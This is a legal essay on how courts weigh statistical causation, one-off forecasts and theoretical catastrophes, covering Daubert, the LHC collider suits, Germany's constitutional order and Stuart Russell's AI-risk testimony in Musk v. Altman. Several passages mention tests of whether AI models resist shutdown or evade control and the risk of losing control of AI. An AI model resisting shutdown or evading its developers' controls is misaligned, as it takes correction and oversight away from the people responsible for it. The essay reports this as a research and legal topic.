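The Supreme Court sent *Daubert* back to the Ninth Circuit, where Judge Alex Kozinski (1995) set out a rule in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* that many courts have since used to decide whether statistics can prove the cause of an illness. Two children had been born with incomplete limbs after their mothers took Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that about 17.5 million pregnant women had taken. Limb defects also occur in about one in 1,000 births without the drug, and nobody could tell what had caused them by examining a child.

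Suppose that the rate among exposed children is 1.5 in 1,000. Of every three affected children, two would have been affected anyway and one is an extra case. If RR stands for the relative risk, the rate with the drug divided by the rate without it, the probability that the drug caused a particular child's defect is

(RR − 1) / RR.

A relative risk of 1.5 gives a 33 per cent probability of causation, 2 gives 50 per cent, and 3 gives 67 per cent. Kozinski reasoned that the families needed a relative risk above 2 to show that Bendectin was more likely than not the cause. None of their statistical experts claimed one, so he ruled that their evidence would not help a jury.

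The rule depends only on relative risk, so a chemical that raises a risk from 1 in a million to 3 in a million passes, while one that raises it from 20 to 35 per cent fails, although the second does far more harm. Kozinski acknowledged in a footnote that the results would sometimes be unjust. When the relative risk is below 2, as in Breyer's illustration in *Buckley*, people whose illness was caused by the exposure cannot recover on the statistics alone. When it is 3, everyone who was exposed and fell ill can recover, including the third of them who would have fallen ill anyway.

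Epidemiologists have a more basic criticism, which Sander Greenland and James Robins developed in the late 1980s. The formula counts extra cases, but an exposure can also harm people who would have fallen ill without it. For example, a chemical might cause cancer at 60 in people who would otherwise have got it at 70. By the age of 80, the exposed and unexposed groups would have had the same number of cancers, so the relative risk would be 1 and the formula would give a probability of zero. Yet the chemical would have made every one of those patients ill ten years early. If the exposure never protects anyone, the formula gives a minimum, and the true probability of causation may be much higher. Statisticians ordinarily cannot work out how much higher without a theory of how the disease develops. Joiner's claim was partly of this kind, since he said PCBs had brought his cancer forward by many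 years.

The relative risk is also an average. In another footnote, Kozinski accepted that a plaintiff could combine a figure below 2 with facts about herself. A smoker who never drinks, for example, might show that smoking more than doubles the risk among non-drinkers, even if it does not in the population as a whole. This is hard to reconcile with his ruling that figures below 2 tend to disprove causation. A plaintiff cannot win with a figure of 1.8 alone, but it could help a jury that also has other evidence.

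### What a one-off forecast can offer

The doubling rule works only with counts of cases both with and without the exposure. No such counts exist for a one-off forecast, meaning a forecast of something that has never happened and could happen at most once. In 2026, judges in two California trials limited or excluded testimony containing such forecasts about AI. The table applies the *Daubert* factors to a forecast that people will lose control of an AI system.

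| Factor | What the forecaster could offer | What she could not |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Experiments on single steps, such as whether current models resist shutdown | A trial of the whole sequence |
| Peer review | Published arguments that critics have examined | A check on the final figure |
| Error rate | Her record on questions that have since been settled | A record on comparable disasters |
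| Standards | A written procedure for choosing experts and combining their answers | An agreed way to choose the starting assumptions |
| Acceptance | Evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously | Agreement on its size |

A forecaster's good record is only limited evidence that her small probabilities are accurate. Suppose she has given a 1 per cent chance to each of 100 unrelated events, and none has happened. The chance of that result was 37 per cent if 1 per cent was right (0.99¹⁰⁰), and 90 per cent if the true figure was ten times smaller. The record therefore favours the lower figure only weakly. It would take about 300 such forecasts without a single event to show, at the usual 5 per cent level, that 1 per cent was too high. Even then, a judge could doubt that her record on elections and earthquakes is good evidence of how well she forecasts AI.

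Kozinski admitted that some of the factors could not apply even to the Bendectin experts, most of whom had only reanalysed other people's studies. He gave more weight to whether an expert had done the research before any lawsuit. This would help many AI researchers, who published their worries long before anyone asked them to testify. It would help less if nearly everyone with the right knowledge worked for one side, as opponents of a particle collider complained.

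Many courts also apply Rule 702 more loosely when a judge decides the facts without a jury, because the rule exists largely to protect juries and a judge can hear evidence and then disregard it. Judges normally decide requests for injunctions this way. The plaintiff in the earlier example, who wanted to stop a training run, might therefore get her expert heard more easily than an accident victim seeking punitive damages from a jury.

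### Projections and expert judgement

Courts routinely hear forecasts. Economists tell juries what an injured worker would have earned, and accountants estimate the profits a company lost. Both work from records of similar people and companies. Many states once refused to compensate new businesses for lost profits because such businesses had no track record, but most now allow it if the expert can point to close enough comparisons.

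Judges have also accepted projections of conditions that nobody has experienced. In *Green Mountain Chrysler v. Crombie* (2007), a federal judge in Vermont let the climate scientist James Hansen testify that warming could pass a tipping point, although carmakers argued that his opinions were unreliable. His forecasts drew on climate models, current measurements and evidence about the distant past. Scientists can test such models by running them on past conditions and comparing the output with what happened. A forecaster who multiplies her own probability estimates for each step of an AI disaster has no comparable way to test the result.

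The Supreme Court has also accepted much weaker forecasts. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), it allowed testimony from psychiatrists who told a Texas jury that a convicted murderer would be violent again, though they had never examined him. The jury had sentenced him to death. The American Psychiatric Association told the Court that such predictions were wrong about two times out of three. Justice Harry Blackmun dissented, and ten years later he wrote the opinion in *Daubert*. The decisions don't formally conflict, because *Barefoot* concerned the Constitution rather than Rule 702, but the testimony would probably have failed the later test.

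Structured expert judgement is meant to make expert opinion easier to check. In the best-known version, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first give ranges for quantities that the organisers already know. If an expert says she is 90 per cent sure of her ranges, about nine in ten of them should contain the true value. The organisers then give more weight to the experts who do well. Researchers have used the method to assess risks from volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents.

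Courts seem to have said little about this method, but existing rules suggest how they might treat it. Rule 703 lets an expert rely on other people's opinions if specialists in the field reasonably do so, and Cooke's scores offer something like an error rate. The judge would still have to decide whether skill on the test questions carries over to the real one, which is the kind of analytical gap at issue in Joiner. The case for admitting an ordinary survey is weaker. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts found that the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 per cent. That is evidence of what researchers believe, but most of them had no particular method for arriving at a number.

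### The judges' manual

Justice Breyer joined the majority in *Joiner* but worried that most judges have no scientific training, and he encouraged them to appoint their own experts. Judges can also consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research office, produces with the National Academies. Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* (2026) reports that the latest edition, published in December 2025, had new chapters on artificial intelligence and climate science.

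On 29 January 2026, 27 state attorneys general demanded that the Center withdraw the climate chapter, and 22 of them also asked Congress to investigate the Center and consider cutting its funds, according to Columbia Law School's *Defending the Climate Science Reference Guide* (2026). The Center removed the chapter on 6 February, about five weeks after publishing it. The National Academies kept it on their own website until August, when they took it down pending an independent review. By then, President Trump had threatened their funding, as Clark (2026) reports in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*. The Academies said the review concerned how the chapter was produced, not whether climate science is valid.

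The attorneys general complained that the chapter's two authors had consulted nobody who disagreed with them. Pielke (2026), in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*, charges more specifically that over 40 per cent of the text on linking extreme weather to climate change came from an article led by Michael Burger, who also works with a law firm that represents cities and counties suing oil companies. The authors replied that scientists and judges had reviewed the chapter, according to Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual* (2026). Jessica Wentz, one of the two, told ProPublica that she knew of no major climate lawsuit in which the parties disputed the science of warming.

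Her reply works better for basic climate science than for the passages Pielke criticises, because such lawsuits may depend on the link between emissions and a particular disaster. Still, borrowed text can be accurate. The removal does not stop any expert from testifying, but it makes judges rely more on the parties to explain how climate models work. A manual chapter on catastrophic AI risk would probably provoke a similar dispute.

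### Weak science and missing data

The Bendectin litigation is the best argument for strict screening. Every published study had found that the drug did not cause birth defects, and the families' experts had not published their contrary findings. The manufacturer nevertheless stopped selling it in 1983 because of the lawsuits. American women went without a useful medicine until 2013, when the FDA approved a drug with the same ingredients. Breyer had this sort of mistake in mind when he wrote in *Joiner* that judges should help ensure liability does not destroy the wrong products. Forecasts need at least as much screening, because an impressive witness can give a jury almost any probability and nothing that happens during the trial will contradict it.

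One objection to these rules is that they treat a question nobody can study like one that scientists have studied and answered. In *Milward v. Acuity* (2011), the plaintiff blamed benzene for his leukaemia, which was so rare that a large enough study was hardly possible. His expert reasoned from related leukaemias and from the damage benzene does to cells, and the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, held that the trial judge should have admitted this testimony. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the decision a major retreat from *Daubert* and *Joiner* in a brief to the Supreme Court, which declined to take the case. Milward later lost because he had no admissible expert to connect benzene with his own illness.

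A lack of data also hurts plaintiffs more than defendants. An expert who wants to testify that a product is safe has to meet the same standard, but the defendant may not need an expert. Kozinski pointed out that Bendectin's maker could win without producing any evidence, because the families had to prove causation. The law professor Margaret Berger argued in 1997 that this rewards companies for not studying their products. Her argument applies well to an AI developer that could test whether its models evade control but chooses not to, and less well to the probability of a worldwide disaster, which the developer can't measure either.

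A judge can admit part of an expert's evidence and exclude the rest. She could let a witness describe how often models evaded shutdown in tests, and explain why more capable models might do the same, but exclude the claim that there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction. The 2023 amendment points towards this kind of division, because judges applying it consider whether each opinion stays within what the method supports. The jury would then hear the test results and some of the reasoning. But a plaintiff who needs a probability estimate, as she would under Weil's proposal for punitive damages, would still not have one.

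## The collider cases (2008 to 2010): lawsuits over a catastrophe known only from theory

Between 2008 and 2010, opponents of a new particle collider asked courts in several countries to act on the danger that it would destroy the Earth. Joiner's experts could at least point to people who had worked with PCBs and died of lung cancer, but this danger had no past cases. The opponents lost everywhere, often for reasons that had little to do with physics. Germany's Constitutional Court did consider how to tell a serious warning of this kind from an empty one, and its answer also works as a legal reply to Pascal's mugging.

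CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in a circular tunnel 27 kilometres round, about 100 metres below the French-Swiss border. The collider speeds up two beams of protons in opposite directions and smashes them together. Its designers planned for collisions with seven times the energy of those at its nearest rival. Each proton carries only about as much energy as a flying mosquito, but the collider packs that energy into a space far smaller than an atom.

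### From a collision to a black hole

For the LHC to destroy the Earth in the way its opponents feared most, four things had to go wrong:

1. A collision creates a microscopic black hole, a speck of matter so compressed that nothing close to it can escape its gravity.
2. The black hole survives instead of vanishing at once.
3. It moves slowly enough to stay inside the Earth.
4. It swallows matter fast enough to consume the planet.

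CERN's *Safety of the LHC* states that the collider could not produce microscopic black holes under Einstein's theory of gravity, but that some speculative theories allow it. Those theories also predict that the black holes would disintegrate immediately. The best-known reason is Hawking radiation, a process by which black holes should lose energy, the smallest ones fastest. Nobody has observed it, so a careful safety case cannot depend on it alone.

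The main argument against the later steps is that cosmic rays, particles from space that sometimes strike the Earth with far more energy than the LHC can produce, have not destroyed the planet. CERN estimates that they have already caused as many collisions on Earth as about a million LHC experiments.

This comparison is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving at great speed. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on, and some of the debris could be slow enough to stay on Earth. This difference doesn't matter for electrically charged black holes, which would stop inside the Earth or the Sun however they arose. But a neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth, while one made by the LHC might stay.

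In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this by studying denser targets. White dwarfs and neutron stars would stop even a neutral black hole, and cosmic rays hit them too. If such black holes could consume a star, these stars would no longer exist. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a study of the dispute, the law professor Eric Johnson explains that the argument relied on eight particular white dwarfs and covered the scenarios in which a black hole would grow quickly. In the other scenarios, it would grow too slowly to be a threat.

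Every step of the feared disaster was theoretical. The safety case also relied on theory to work out how a black hole would slow down and grow, but it started from astronomical measurements, such as the rate of cosmic rays and the ages of stars.

### Sancho v. Department of Energy

Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer in Hawaii, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, filed the best-known American suit in March 2008 (Zyga, 2010, *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*). They had no lawyer. Besides black holes, they feared runaway reactions involving strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same, and magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole.

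No American law forbade the collider, so Wagner and Sancho relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental impact of "major Federal actions". In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii considered whether the US role was large enough to make the collider such an action, not whether it might create a dangerous black hole. The United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9 per cent, and other courts had found that 10 per cent was too little to make a project federal. It had also agreed to help build only 38 of about 1,890 superconducting magnets, and it had no vote on CERN's council. Gillmor dismissed the case in September without deciding whether Wagner and Sancho had standing.

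Gillmor added that the debate concerned more than just physicists, but that it belonged in the political process. That process offered Wagner little help, because the United States did not control the collider, and Congress, which could have withheld money, had already paid for the magnets.

Wagner appealed. By the time the Ninth Circuit decided *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010) that August, the collider was running at half its planned energy. The judges held that he had no standing, because he had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", and a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. Even if it were, they said, the US government did not control CERN, so the government's failure to write an environmental report could not cause the Earth's destruction. Wagner had never properly served the lawsuit on CERN, which did control the collider.

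The ruling is short, and the court designated it non-precedential. It does not discuss cosmic rays, evaporation or any other physics, and the lack of control would have defeated Wagner's case even if he had brought excellent evidence. Someone who sued an American AI developer over its own model would not face that obstacle, but she would still have to explain why her fear was better founded than Wagner's.

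Plaintiffs in Europe also had trouble challenging CERN in court. According to Johnson, a Swiss court dismissed one suit because treaties give the laboratory immunity in Switzerland. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported at the time that the European Court of Human Rights had refused to stop the start-up in September 2008 but had not yet ruled on a complaint that the experiment violated the right to life.

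### The German order

A German woman living in Zürich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, chose a better defendant in Germany, which is a member of CERN and votes on its council. She asked the German courts to make her government press for limiting the collider's energy to a level that older machines had already reached safely. She said that in the worst case the planet had less than five years left. After two lower courts refused an urgent order, she complained to the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG, 2010), which turned her down on 18 February 2010.

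The judges accepted that she could not be expected to wait for a full trial, because the collider would reach the energy she feared before the trial ended, and if she was right she would then have lost her rights for good. They did not object that she had come to court too early.

She relied on the right to life and physical integrity in the German constitution, which obliges the state to protect people as well as to refrain from harming them. The court read this duty broadly, holding that a danger known only from theory may, exceptionally, count as an interference with the right. The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Current scientific and technical knowledge must practically rule out any outcome of "apocalyptic" size from a scientific project. If such a disaster is an intelligible possibility that scientists are discussing, or at least cannot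 completely rule out, the state must take precautions. If the state is itself taking part in the dangerous activity, it must stop.

She might have won on these principles alone, but the court said they apply only if the person giving the warning first shows that there is a danger at all and that her account of it is coherent. Otherwise officials could not distinguish warnings they should investigate from "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies". The table lists the main requirements, with a comparison to the common warning that people will lose control of an AI system.

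| Requirement | The collider complaint | A warning about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Engage with attempts to refute the warning, at a specialist's level | Disputed a theorem that the safety case did not need | Researchers have published arguments and replies to critics |
| Use supporting ideas that fit established knowledge | Cited an "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity", which by her own account nobody had worked out even in outline | Many of the ideas come from ordinary machine learning |
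| Describe a mechanism that others can check independently | Treated the feared disasters as proof that the experiment was dangerous | Testers can check some steps, such as whether models resist shutdown |
| Do more than demand a refutation | Wanted the energy limited until somebody disproved the warning by experiment | Fails if the argument is only that nobody has proved AI safe |

The last requirement matters for AI because people who fear a catastrophe often say that developers should have to prove their systems safe. A legislature can impose that burden, but under the German order a citizen cannot create it merely by issuing a warning.

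Finally, the judges said that the size of the feared harm, even the annihilation of the Earth, does not excuse leaving out these steps. They distinguished the court's earlier decisions on nuclear power, in which everyone agreed that radioactivity kills but disagreed about whether engineers could contain it. In the collider case, the dispute was over whether the collider would produce anything dangerous.

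A wire report, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), quotes the court as finding the woman "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". The headline overstates the requirement, since she did not have to prove that the world would end, or even that it probably would.

### An answer to Pascal's mugging

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of Pascal's mugging in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fortune. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger raises the promised reward until it is worth more than the wallet even when multiplied by the tiny probability Pascal gives to his telling the truth. Pascal, who always maximises expected value, hands the wallet over.

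A court that multiplied probability by harm would be open to the same trick. Suppose a judge stops any project that would cause at least one death on average, and gives a stranger's story a 1 in 1 trillion chance of being true. If the stranger says that an experiment will kill 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 0.008, and the judge allows the experiment. If the stranger adds that it would also prevent 10,000 trillion future births, and the judge counts those as lost lives, the expected loss rises to 10,000 lives and the judge stops the experiment, even though the story is no more believable than before.

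Under the German rule, a complainant gains nothing by claiming a larger harm, because the judges consider the size of the harm only after he has given a coherent account of the danger. Giving that account takes more work than naming a huge number, since he must describe a mechanism that specialists can check and must respond to their objections. The BVerfG said that if it accepted dangers invented for the occasion, people could stop any research project by composing a suitable warning.

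Another reason not to start with the size of the harm is that both sides can claim extinction is at stake. Johnson reports that the physicist Stephen Hawking called the LHC vital to keeping humanity from stagnating and eventually dying out. A judge who gave weight to every claim about extinction would have to count Hawking's claim as a reason to switch the collider on.

The rule doesn't solve the whole problem, because a coherent story can still be extremely improbable. For those cases the court relied on the phrase "practically excluded", which it did not quantify. In its view, doubts beyond the limits of present knowledge are a residual risk that all citizens have to bear, since nobody can exclude every surprise and research would otherwise be impossible. This gives the state a point beyond which it may disregard a risk. It also means that a well-informed mugger with a published paper and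 a coherent mechanism would pass the first stage, and the government would have to answer him. That seems right, provided that answering him is much less of a burden than stopping the experiment.

### Coherent according to whom?

The BVerfG said that courts cannot settle scientific controversies. The government has to gather and weigh the evidence, considering every defensible view without having to follow each one, and judges only check that it has done so properly. But a judge who decides whether a warning reaches a specialist's level, or contradicts the accepted knowledge of a field, is already making a scientific judgement. The court did this partly by looking at things lawyers can assess, such as whether anyone had published the theory or worked it out. That was enough for the "atto-quasar", but it would be less useful against a polished argument with a subtle mistake.

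Relying on the government is awkward in a different way, because Germany was helping to pay for the collider. The court's own principle required a state to stop taking part in anything that might have apocalyptic consequences, but the court let Germany decide, within wide limits, whether the collider might have them.

The case was much easier because physicists nearly all agreed. As the court described the debate, even the minority claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, which depended on many uncertain premises, and the majority thought the models had been refuted. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports that a court in North Rhine-Westphalia later went further, citing CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008 and finding that a danger was impossible according to the state of science.

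Suppose instead that a third of the specialists thought the danger real and gave positive reasons. Their warning would surely be coherent, and a government could hardly call the disaster "practically excluded" while a third of the field disagreed. That suggests a duty to act. But the court also said that judges need not help unproven theories to prevail, and that they should leave the choice between competing experts to the government. The court would probably have to give up one of these positions, and the order does not indicate which.

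AI looks more like this harder case than the collider. Many researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, and the heads of leading AI companies have signed a statement to that effect. A German court that followed the order's reasoning might require the government to investigate the risk thoroughly, but still accept whatever it concluded.

### Injunctions when the harm is everything

The American cases ended before any judge had to decide whether the collider was too dangerous to run. Johnson worked out what would happen if a judge had to. The plaintiffs would ask for a preliminary injunction, which stops an activity until the trial is over. At the time, some federal courts granted such an injunction if the plaintiff raised "serious questions" and the balance of hardships tipped "sharply" in her favour.

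An injunction would delay one of the most ambitious experiments in history, perhaps for years, and leave thousands of people without work, but without an injunction everybody might die. The second hardship is always greater, so the case depends on whether the plaintiffs have raised serious questions. Johnson doubts that a judge could tell. The judge might have ten days before the hearing, and a leading CERN physicist thought that Giddings and Mangano's paper might be too difficult even for reasonably well-educated physicists from other specialities.

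Expert witnesses would help a court less than usual. The opponents' theory could not be definitively tested without risking the catastrophe it predicted. General acceptance among physicists favoured CERN, but the complaint was that physicists had misjudged the risk of their own experiment. And, as Johnson notes, the experts on each side had a personal stake, because they feared for either their livelihoods or their lives.

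Less than seven weeks after Gillmor dismissed *Sancho*, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008) made preliminary injunctions harder to get. The case concerned naval sonar training off southern California, in waters with at least 37 species of marine mammal. NRDC, the group from the methyl bromide case, said the sonar injured the animals. The lower courts had restricted the training, reasoning that a plaintiff with a strong legal claim needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The majority called this too lenient. As FDA Law Blog's *Supreme Court Clarifies Preliminary Injunction Standard* (2008) explains, a plaintiff must show that she is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that the order would serve the public interest.

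Neither test handles an improbable catastrophe well. If the alleged harm is a 1 in 1 million chance of human extinction, the enormous hardship almost decides the outcome under the older test. Under *Winter*, the plaintiff loses because the harm is not likely, however large it would be. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, wanted a sliding scale on which a strong legal claim could make up for a lower likelihood of harm. That would have suited the sonar case better than the collider case, where the harm was unlikely and the legal claim was weak.

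The majority in *Winter* accepted predictions more readily when they came from the Navy. The appeals court had dismissed the Navy's worries about readiness for war as speculative, but the majority deferred to senior officers' forecasts. It said the Navy did not have to wait until it could no longer train enough sailors, because "By then it may be too late." Opponents of the collider could have made the same argument. The officers' professional experience of what they were predicting is a reason to trust them more, but their forecast of a future war still rested on judgement rather than counted cases. An AI developer with military customers could use this part of the opinion against anyone who tried to stop a training run.

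Johnson's best precedent for the plaintiffs is *Harris Stanley Coal v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946). A coal company wanted to remove the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above a railway, and experts were about evenly split on whether this would cause a dangerous landslide. The trial judge refused an injunction because a slide would have to coincide with a passing train. The appeals court reversed him, writing that "A court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

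Judges who took those words literally would have to close most mines and railways. The case also resembles the German nuclear decisions more than the collider case. Everyone knew that removing pillars can bring down a hillside and that a landslide can wreck a train, so the court was excusing the low probability of harm, not doubt about whether such harm was possible.

### Burden, probability and loss

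Johnson also tried the standard formula for negligence, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about an unattended barge. A person should take a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the loss. If a $500 repair would prevent a 1 in 100 chance of a $100,000 accident, the expected loss is $1,000 and the owner should pay for the repair.

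Giddings and Mangano had concluded that black holes from the LHC posed no risk "of any significance whatsoever". If the end of the world is an infinite loss, that conclusion can lead to opposite results, depending on the probability it implies. If the probability is 1 in 1 trillion, the expected loss is infinite and no burden is too great. If it is exactly zero, Johnson takes the expected loss to be zero, though mathematicians usually leave zero times infinity undefined, which would not help a judge either.

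Putting a finite value on extinction avoids an infinite expected loss, but the result of the cost-benefit analysis is still unstable. In 2004 Judge Richard Posner analysed the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island, New York, which some people feared would produce strangelets. He estimated benefits of $2.1 billion, costs of $1.7 billion and a 1 in 1 million chance of disaster over ten years. He valued the loss from extinction at $600 trillion, using $50,000 for each of 6 billion lives and doubling the total to allow for future people. Discounting reduced this to $500 trillion, so the expected loss was $500 million and the collider had a net cost of $100 million.

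Johnson changed two of the guesses slightly. He used benefits of $350 million a year instead of $250 million, and $35,000 per life, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have forgotten Posner's doubling for future people, but restoring it still leaves a gain of about $950 million. The change in the value of a life alone turns Posner's loss into a gain of about $50 million.

Johnson then tried other values for the loss. The table uses Posner's costs and benefits to show the highest chance of disaster at which RHIC would still have been worth running.

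| Value of the loss | Basis | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The common law pays nothing for death itself | Any |
| $500 trillion | Posner's figure after discounting | 1 in 1.25 million |
| $30 quadrillion | 6 billion lives at $5 million each | 1 in 75 million |
| $3.87 septillion | 6 billion people living on for 5 billion years, at $129,000 per person per year | About 1 in 10 quadrillion |
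| Infinite | No price is high enough | None |

Physicists could not distinguish the last two rows by experiment, and probably could not distinguish the two above them either. The formula is still useful because it shows that a small chance of extinction can matter more than a large chance of a damaged barge. But a judge who uses it determines the answer by choosing a value for L, even when claiming to have calculated it.

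### Judging the scientists

If a judge can't assess the physics or rely on the formula, Johnson proposes that she assess the people and the process behind the assurances of safety. He would have her ask about four things:

1. whether the underlying theory is sound and settled;
2. whether the scientists may have made ordinary mistakes in applying it;
3. whether group loyalty or wishful thinking led them to neglect the danger;
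4. whether they had an interest in the answer.

On the first question, Johnson thinks the theory was changing too fast. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make black holes. In 2001 theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. A 2003 report relied on the black holes evaporating, a pioneer of evaporation theory questioned this in 2004, and the white dwarf argument followed in 2008. Johnson calls the earlier arguments abandoned, which is a little unfair to the evaporation argument. CERN still says that any black holes would evaporate, and has only added an argument that works even if they don't.

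For ordinary mistakes he draws on the researchers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. When an expert calculates a tiny probability, they point out, it holds only if her argument is right. The full probability of a disaster X is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where A means that the argument is sound. They cite studies of a life-sciences database, which show that journals retract at least 6.3 of every 100,000 papers. Suppose a safety argument has that chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The second term is then about 1 in 16 million, some 60 times larger than an expert's estimate of 1 in 1 billion.

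Physicists have made such mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 5 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out reactions in one form of lithium. The fallout killed a member of a Japanese fishing crew. Before RHIC opened, one safety paper put the chance of disaster at no more than 1 in 5,000 and treated this as leaving a comfortable margin. With 6 billion people alive, a risk that high would mean 1.2 million deaths on average. After the physicist Adrian Kent criticised the reasoning, a revised version lowered the limit to 1 in 50,000 and no longer said what level of risk was acceptable.

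Taken too far, this argument leaves a judge open to Pascal's mugger again. Nobody can refute a story with perfect certainty, so a judge who always adds a little for the chance that the refutation is wrong can never bring the probability close enough to zero to dismiss the story. The example's figure of 1 in 1,000 was also a guess, and the right number might be a million times smaller, because a flawed proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous.

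Johnson is most persuasive on the last two questions, because judges investigate motives and office politics all the time. A court could order CERN to hand over internal messages and question its staff under oath. He describes a talk at which John Ellis, a CERN physicist, asked any colleagues who believed that microscopic black holes would be stable to raise their hands, then joked that he was holding a laser. The safety review also came from inside CERN. The title page of its German translation lists Ellis, Giudice and their co-authors at CERN's theory division, although one had a permanent post in Moscow. Another, Mangano, had co-written the white dwarf paper on which the review relied. Johnson says a drug company would cause a scandal if it approved its own product this way.

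CERN replies that anonymous referees checked the paper, outside scientists on its policy committee endorsed the review, and three professional physics societies agreed with the conclusions. These checks have some value, but many of the people qualified to carry them out would also have wanted to see the experiment's results. The physicist Francesco Calogero had suggested a better arrangement, in which one team assesses the danger as objectively as possible while another tries to prove that the experiment is unsafe.

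Johnson didn't say whether a judge should stop the collider, and he thought a disaster unlikely. His method has a weakness that he only partly addresses. Almost any large project has loyal staff, money already spent and reviewers who know one another, so his questions will nearly always find some reason for doubt. The answers can show that an assurance deserves less trust, but not that there is a danger. The German order has roughly the opposite weakness, since the judges examined the warning closely but accepted the assurance with little inquiry into who had written it. A court would do better to use both methods, starting with the German test so that it doesn't order a search of a laboratory's files whenever somebody predicts a catastrophe.

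In 2009, Johnson named AI as a technology that might one day lead to such a case. His questions would suit it well, because AI companies do much of their own safety testing and a court could obtain the records. But the companies could not use the physicists' strongest argument, which was that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without catastrophe. There is no comparable natural record for AI systems more capable than the people trying to control them.

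## Musk v. Altman and the Stop AI prosecution (2026): AI extinction risk in two California courts

The American collider lawsuit ended before a judge had to decide whether a jury could hear expert testimony about the end of the world. In March 2026 a federal judge in Oakland, California, faced that question in a case about AI. The expert was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. Russell also testified that year at a criminal trial in San Francisco, where prosecutors had charged a retired teacher over a protest in which demonstrators chained shut the doors of an AI company.

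Elon Musk helped start OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board three years later. In 2024 he sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that they had broken their commitments to him by pursuing profit. By then Musk had his own AI company, xAI. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in Oakland. Neither it nor the Stop AI trial was meant to settle whether AI is dangerous.

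### Russell's four opinions

Musk's lawyers wanted Russell to give the jury four opinions. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers listed them in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), dated 25 March. In slightly shortened form, they were:

1. AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
2. Without investment and further progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction.
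3. Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks, despite the safety risks.
4. If nobody adequately addresses the risks of AI, they could become catastrophic.

OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell. In its motion, the company called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views speculative and alarmist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The article notes that Altman and Russell had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

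Gonzalez Rogers admitted the first three opinions. She found Russell qualified because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published widely on its safety. OpenAI objected that he had not examined the company's safety practices, but she thought his general account of AI's power and risks could still help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. Those risks were part of Musk's account of why OpenAI had started as a charity.

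The third opinion faced a separate objection, that it rested on Russell's "say-so" and an anonymous news article. Although a similar objection succeeded in *Joiner*, the judge here held that Russell's long experience was enough support, and noted that he had also cited the enormous private investment in AI.

The judge allowed a federal jury to hear Russell's view that AI presents "substantial risks". She did not compare his phrase with the standing cases, where a "substantial risk" is one large enough to sue over. She also said little about how he had reached his second opinion, which she admitted based on his qualifications and its relevance.

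### Why she excluded the fourth

Russell's report cited probabilities that AI will cause human extinction. OpenAI said they came entirely from unsourced hearsay that he had not analysed. (Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true.) At a hearing on 13 March, Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt the probabilities as his own.

That concession was very damaging. Experts may rely on other people's work to form an opinion, but the judge held that they cannot simply repeat those people's statements to the jury. If Russell had repeated another forecaster's figure, OpenAI could not have cross-examined the forecaster, and Russell could have deflected any question about the figure by saying it wasn't his.

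Her other reason was Federal Rule of Evidence 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. She found that the danger did outweigh the value to the extent that the fourth opinion relied on unsupported probabilities.

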